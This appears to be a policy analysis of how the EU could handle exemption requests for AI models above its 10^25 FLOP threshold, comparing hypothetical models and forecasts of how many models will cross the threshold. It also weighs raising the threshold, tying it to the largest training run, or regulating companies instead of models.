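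The EU requires developers to notify it within two weeks, often before the model exists, which makes good evidence hard to supply. A regulator could therefore decide in two stages, first using forecasts and then, before release, using independent tests of the finished model.

### A margin for error and improvement

A developer shouldn't qualify for an exemption just because its model scores one point below the capability threshold, since tests tend to understate a model's abilities and models improve after testing. When providers judge whether a risk is acceptable, the code requires them to include a safety margin for under-performance in tests, later gains in ability and the failure of safeguards.

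If a regulator adds 10 points to every score for testing error and 15 for later improvement, Model A's scores in science, mathematics, software engineering and finding security flaws rise to 78%, 75%, 70% and 66%. The reference model scores 84%, 86%, 76% and 78%, so Model A still trails in every domain, and would do so with a total margin of up to 30 points. If officials compare the models domain by domain, Model B would not qualify even without a margin, because it already beats the reference model at finding security flaws.

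A margin that covered every possible improvement would exempt almost nobody. Even Model A would score above the reference model after adding a gain like o1's from reasoning training and 10 points for testing error. A moderate margin with a new review after substantial training is more sensible, if the regulator can enforce the review.

### Who carries the uncertainty

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Under the cost test, neither side can show whether Model B's p is 0.1% or 1%, so the side with the burden loses. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden because it knows its model best. Published benchmarks and reference scores would make that burden easier to meet for weak models.

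From the start of the assessment, a provider should have to protect the model's parameters, report serious incidents and test before release, because these duties guard against irreversible harm. Detailed reports and internal governance rules can usually wait until the request is decided. Under the code, a provider has to finalise its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If Model A's developer had signed the code and notified on 15 March 2027, its framework would be due by 12 April, probably before it had an answer to its request.

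A deadline for decisions would help, and the code's chairs asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. They had drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. The rules must also say what happens when officials miss the deadline. Automatic acceptance could let an understaffed office exempt a dangerous model by accident, while automatic refusal would mean the deadline achieves little. A missed deadline could instead exempt only models that score far below the published reference scores in every domain. Under that rule, Model A would be exempt and Model B would still have to wait for a decision.

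Published decisions would show the next applicant how much evidence is enough, and outside researchers could challenge a result that looked too low.

### Conditions, expiry and renewed review

A regulator can grant partial relief, with conditions, when a full exemption would be unsafe. Model B's developer might escape some of the heavier duties if it kept the model on its own servers, checked the identity of customers who used it for security work, reported misuse and let outside testers regularly attack its filters. Officials could check each condition only while the developer controls the model, so a conditional exemption should forbid publishing the parameters.

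How long an exemption lasts should depend on the test the developer met. If a developer qualifies because its model trails the frontier, its case usually gets stronger with time, and frequent renewals would cost money for little benefit. But the regulator has to keep the reference scores current, because old scores would be too low and would keep harmless models under the duties. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas is doubling every eight months.

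An exemption granted because a model lacks a dangerous ability should expire sooner, perhaps after a year, because users can get more out of an unchanged model as tools and prompting methods improve. The developer would then repeat the tests with current tools. Six months is a better limit for exemptions based on safeguards, since attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. The code already calls for updated reports on a provider's most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

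Some changes to a model should prompt a review before its exemption expires. The code requires a new report when further post-training, additional tools or more computation per answer materially change what a model can do. For a deliberate change, the provider has to finish the new assessment before customers get the updated model. An exemption could use the same triggers. After each such change, the developer would rerun a few light benchmarks and would face a full review only if a score had risen into the safety margin. A trigger based only on training compute would miss a model that gained a new ability from better tools.

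### The three models compared

Model A is above the EU threshold, and its developer is asking for relief. To compare it with the others, assume that the Commission has designated Model B, and that a new rule counts both companies' training together and places duties on the maker of Model C. Model C scores 72% in science, 74% in mathematics, 66% in software engineering and 85% at finding security flaws, an average of 74%. The reference model averages 81%, and the regulator's fixed bar for finding security flaws is 70%. None of the models comes near the bars for other dangerous abilities. Compliance costs €2 million in each case.

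| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not among the most advanced, on average | Exempt | Exempt without a margin; covered with 25 points added | Exempt without a margin; covered with 25 points added |
| Not among the most advanced, in any domain | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Lacks named dangerous abilities | Exempt, even with 25 points added | Covered | Covered |
| Safeguards make it equally safe | Exempt, if its developer can examine a stronger accepted model | Covered, or partial relief with conditions | Covered until its maker tests its own safeguards |
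| Duties cost more than the harm prevented | Exempt if L is €20 million, since p can be as high as 10% | Depends on the burden of proof if L is €1 billion | Depends on the burden of proof if L is €1 billion |
| Not arranged to avoid the rule | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless evidence of a plan appears |

The ability tests give conflicting results for Models B and C because averaging hides the models' skill at finding security flaws. The 25-point margin still covers both models, but for a poor reason, since it would also cover a model with the same average and no unusual hacking skill.

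Models B and C get different answers only on safeguards. Further training can remove a model's refusals, so the tests that Model B's developer ran on its filters don't carry over to Model C. If Model C's maker applies its own filters, it has to test them itself.

All three models pass the avoidance test, including the two that are better than the reference model at finding security flaws. If passing were enough, the regulator would exempt those two.

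Only Model A is exempt under every risk test, but reasoning training could bring it so close to the reference model that the duties would apply again under almost any safety margin.

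## Exempting models one by one or moving the threshold

Deciding exemptions one by one works for an occasional case like Model A. If dozens of ordinary models cross a fixed threshold every year, a regulator can keep deciding each request, raise the threshold, tie it to the largest training run so far, or place the duties on companies instead of models. The choice depends largely on how many models the regulator expects to cross the threshold.

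### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They first project the total computing power used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. That figure is a weighted average of 3.4, estimated from chip supply, and 6.3, estimated from past growth in training compute, with three times as much weight on the lower estimate. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

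Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs and report the median and a range containing 90% of the results.

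| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The totals are cumulative and worldwide, so they include models that nobody offers in the EU. They leave out models that other companies have modified. The ranges contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning built the forecast from data for the same years.

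Epoch AI counts 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and lists another 22 that it can't rule out. Its newest entries seem to date from mid-2025, so the count fits a forecast of 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. The count is too early to check the same forecast's figure of 77 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI inferred many of the compute totals from benchmark scores, a method that is typically off by a factor of about 2.2.

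The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks less secure. Epoch AI's list gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models, and only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030 it projects 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

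Both central forecasts assume that the largest training runs keep growing quickly. Since they were made, OpenAI has trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models have stayed under 10^26. Developers seem to be spending more of their compute on other things, and they probably aren't short of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than the 2.25-fold growth in chip capacity behind Kumar and Manning's lower estimate.

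### What the requests would cost

The median forecast is for 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027. Kumar and Manning expect about 16 models that year to be within a factor of ten of the largest run, which leaves about 24, or 60%, with less than a tenth of its compute. If developers ask for relief for 60% of new models, the AI Office would get 24 requests in 2027 and 29 in 2028, or roughly 49 and 63 at the top of the forecast range.

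According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. We assume that a full review takes four officials six weeks, a quick check takes two officials two weeks, and each official works 44 weeks a year.

| 2027 forecast | Requests | Officials needed for full reviews | Officials needed for quick checks |
|---|---|---|---|
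| Median | 24 | 13 | 2 |
| Top of the range | 49 | 27 | 4 |

Full reviews would occupy between a third and two thirds of the safety staff, who must also supervise the strongest models. Quick checks would be manageable even at the top of the range, but they work only if officials have published reference scores for comparison.

Many of the requests may also arrive together. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply. If 60% of those 33 models prompted a request, the office would get another 20 at about the same time, though developers will have withdrawn some of the older models by then.

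### The dispute over the EU's number

France asked the Commission in January 2025 to update the threshold, criteria and indicators before the duties for model providers began that August, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The only European models on Epoch AI's list are two from the French company Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and both would fall below a threshold of 10^26.

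Governments protecting their own companies were not the only supporters of an update. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, backed a revision along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In October 2025, heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported that Germany also wanted criteria beyond computing power. The next month CCIA Europe complained that the Digital Omnibus had not raised an "outdated" threshold.

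The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Article 51(3) bases such changes on technological developments, so helping local firms would be a weak legal justification on its own.

Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to an ability, for instance by building better defences, which is a reason to raise it. Another reason to raise it is that officials can assess only a limited number of models.

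The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and gave work on the other systemic-risk criteria a lower priority than before. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for the largest models continued as planned.

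As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP and the Commission doesn't appear to have proposed another.

### Raising the number

Model A would fall below a higher threshold, so its developer wouldn't need to request an exemption, and developers could still check the threshold before planning a training run. But in the median forecast, 81 models will be above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore give the Commission only around two years before it faced as many models again.

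The median forecast is 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 23 more in 2027. Unless developers keep training smaller models than forecast, a threshold at that level would soon cover more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on.

Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop training just below it, and they lose little performance by doing so. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a developer that planned a run 5% over the threshold could cut it to just under and increase the model's error by less than 1%. Model A's developer could have cut its run from 1.4 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP with about 5% more error. For a commercially weak model, the developer might prefer this to months of heavier duties and an uncertain rebuttal. Raising the threshold shifts this incentive to larger developers, whereas fast decisions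 on requests would reduce it.

Regulators must also decide how often to move the threshold. The first recommendations from California's annual review under SB 53 are due by 1 January 2027, but any change needs a new statute, which would normally take effect in 2028 at the earliest. By then, in the median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will have almost doubled, from 24 to 47. The twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues propose would lead to faster changes in the EU, where the Commission can act on the results itself. To keep the rules predictable, the Commission could review the threshold every six months but give developers at least six months' notice of a change.

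### Tying the number to the largest run

A relative threshold covers every model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning test a threshold of one tenth. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, close to the number that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. The range is wide, from 6 to 35 models a year, but the median doesn't climb as it does under a fixed threshold.

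A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is less predictable than a fixed one. If Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, were the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and Model D at 4.0 × 10^25 would be just below it. If a rival then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 2 × 10^26, and a developer with a model at 10^26 would become exempt because of a decision it had no part in. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, but developers rarely publish this figure, and the largest model may be one that only its developer's staff use.

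Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across several leading models instead of a single run. A regulator could then publish the threshold a year ahead, which would remove most of the uncertainty. But the threshold would depend on a forecast, and forecasts of the largest runs have recently been too high.

Relative thresholds work worst for efficient but dangerous models. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26. A year later the largest run has grown 4.5-fold, so the threshold is 4.5 × 10^26. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen tenfold, which is Ho's best guess for a year, another developer can match last year's leading model with 10^26 FLOP, less than a quarter of the new threshold. This is acceptable if the law aims to spot new abilities when they first appear, since officials will already have examined the earlier model,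 but it is a serious gap if the law aims to control everyone who has those abilities.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Only 12 developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development each year, or whose training runs together exceed a set amount of compute. Officials would then supervise a short, slowly changing list of companies.

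Many of the heavier duties fit a company-based rule. Protecting parameters from theft, reporting incidents and keeping good internal controls depend on how a company operates, and it would make little sense for a developer to guard one model carefully and neglect a slightly smaller one on the same servers. A company-based rule also removes most of the benefit of splitting runs within a company or keeping a large teacher model in-house. It would cover the advanced Claude models that were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Few companies would stay small to avoid the rule, because companies generally want to grow, as Hyperdimensional observed about banks.

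The main objection is that a company's size is a poor measure of the danger its models pose. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls size as a proxy for risk "deeply flawed and discriminatory". The association was criticizing lighter rules for small firms, and it wants the same relief for its large members, but the point applies equally to rules aimed at big companies. Model C beats the reference model at finding security flaws, and its maker needed only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to produce it. A small company could do the same with a model it had downloaded.

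A company threshold therefore works better as an addition to model thresholds than as a replacement for them. It could determine which companies have company-wide duties, while a model's compute or capabilities determine whether it needs thorough testing. California's law already combines both kinds of threshold, but its revenue test matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold.

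| Option | Predictability | Workload in 2027 | Incentive to stay just under | Efficient but dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide requests at 10^25 | Clear line, uncertain outcome until decisions are public | About 24 requests | Strong if decisions are slow | Misses Model B |
| Raise the line to 10^26 | Clear until the next change | About 23 new models to supervise | Strong, for larger developers | Misses Model B, Model C and most 2026 Claude models |
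| One tenth of the largest run | Poor, unless the regulator publishes the line ahead | About 16 new models to supervise | Weaker, because the line is hard to aim for | Misses more as efficiency improves |
| Regulate companies | Good, since few companies enter or leave | Perhaps 12 to 20 companies | Weak | Covers large companies' models, misses small companies' |

None of the thresholds in the table would cover Model B if its developer is small, so the Commission would still need its power to designate individual models. For the next two years, deciding exemption requests quickly looks better for the EU than raising the threshold. Quick decisions would need a handful of officials, and the Commission would still get early notice of models between 10^25 and 10^26, where some of the strongest models now are. If the requests turned out to need full reviews, the case for raising the threshold would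 be stronger.

### Models already classified when the line moves

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to any model between the old threshold and the new one. About 53 models worldwide will be in that band at the end of 2026, according to the median forecast. Some may still have high-impact capabilities, so their providers would be unsure whether their duties had ended.

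The Commission could settle this during the three-month objection period. It could list the affected models when it adopts the act, check them during those three months, and designate any that still match the most advanced models. The rest would leave the class when the act took effect, without a request from their developers. If each model took one official four weeks, checking all 53 would occupy about 16 officials for 13 weeks. Model A would leave the class, and its developer's pending rebuttal would no longer matter. Models that the Commission had designated individually should stay in the class until it reassessed them, because their classification never depended on the threshold.

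The act should also state that breaches committed before the change remain punishable. Otherwise, a provider that expected the threshold to rise would have a reason to ignore its duties and wait.

Lowering the threshold would instead give providers new duties for models they have already released. The original rules gave providers of existing models two years to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, but that would be too long for a model that the Commission has just decided is potentially dangerous. Notification, incident reporting and protection against theft could start within weeks, and the remaining duties within six months, the period that gatekeepers get under the Digital Markets Act. Securing the parameters would be pointless for a model that anyone can already download, so its provider should concentrate on testing it and warning its users.

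A relative threshold would move so often that models near it could enter and leave the class several times. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator sets the threshold at the start of each quarter for models trained during that quarter, so developers know which rule applies to their own runs. The class would still grow by about 15 models a year unless models could leave it. A regulator could remove a model from the class once it had been below the current threshold for a year, if new tests showed no dangerous ability that stronger, freely available models didn't already have.
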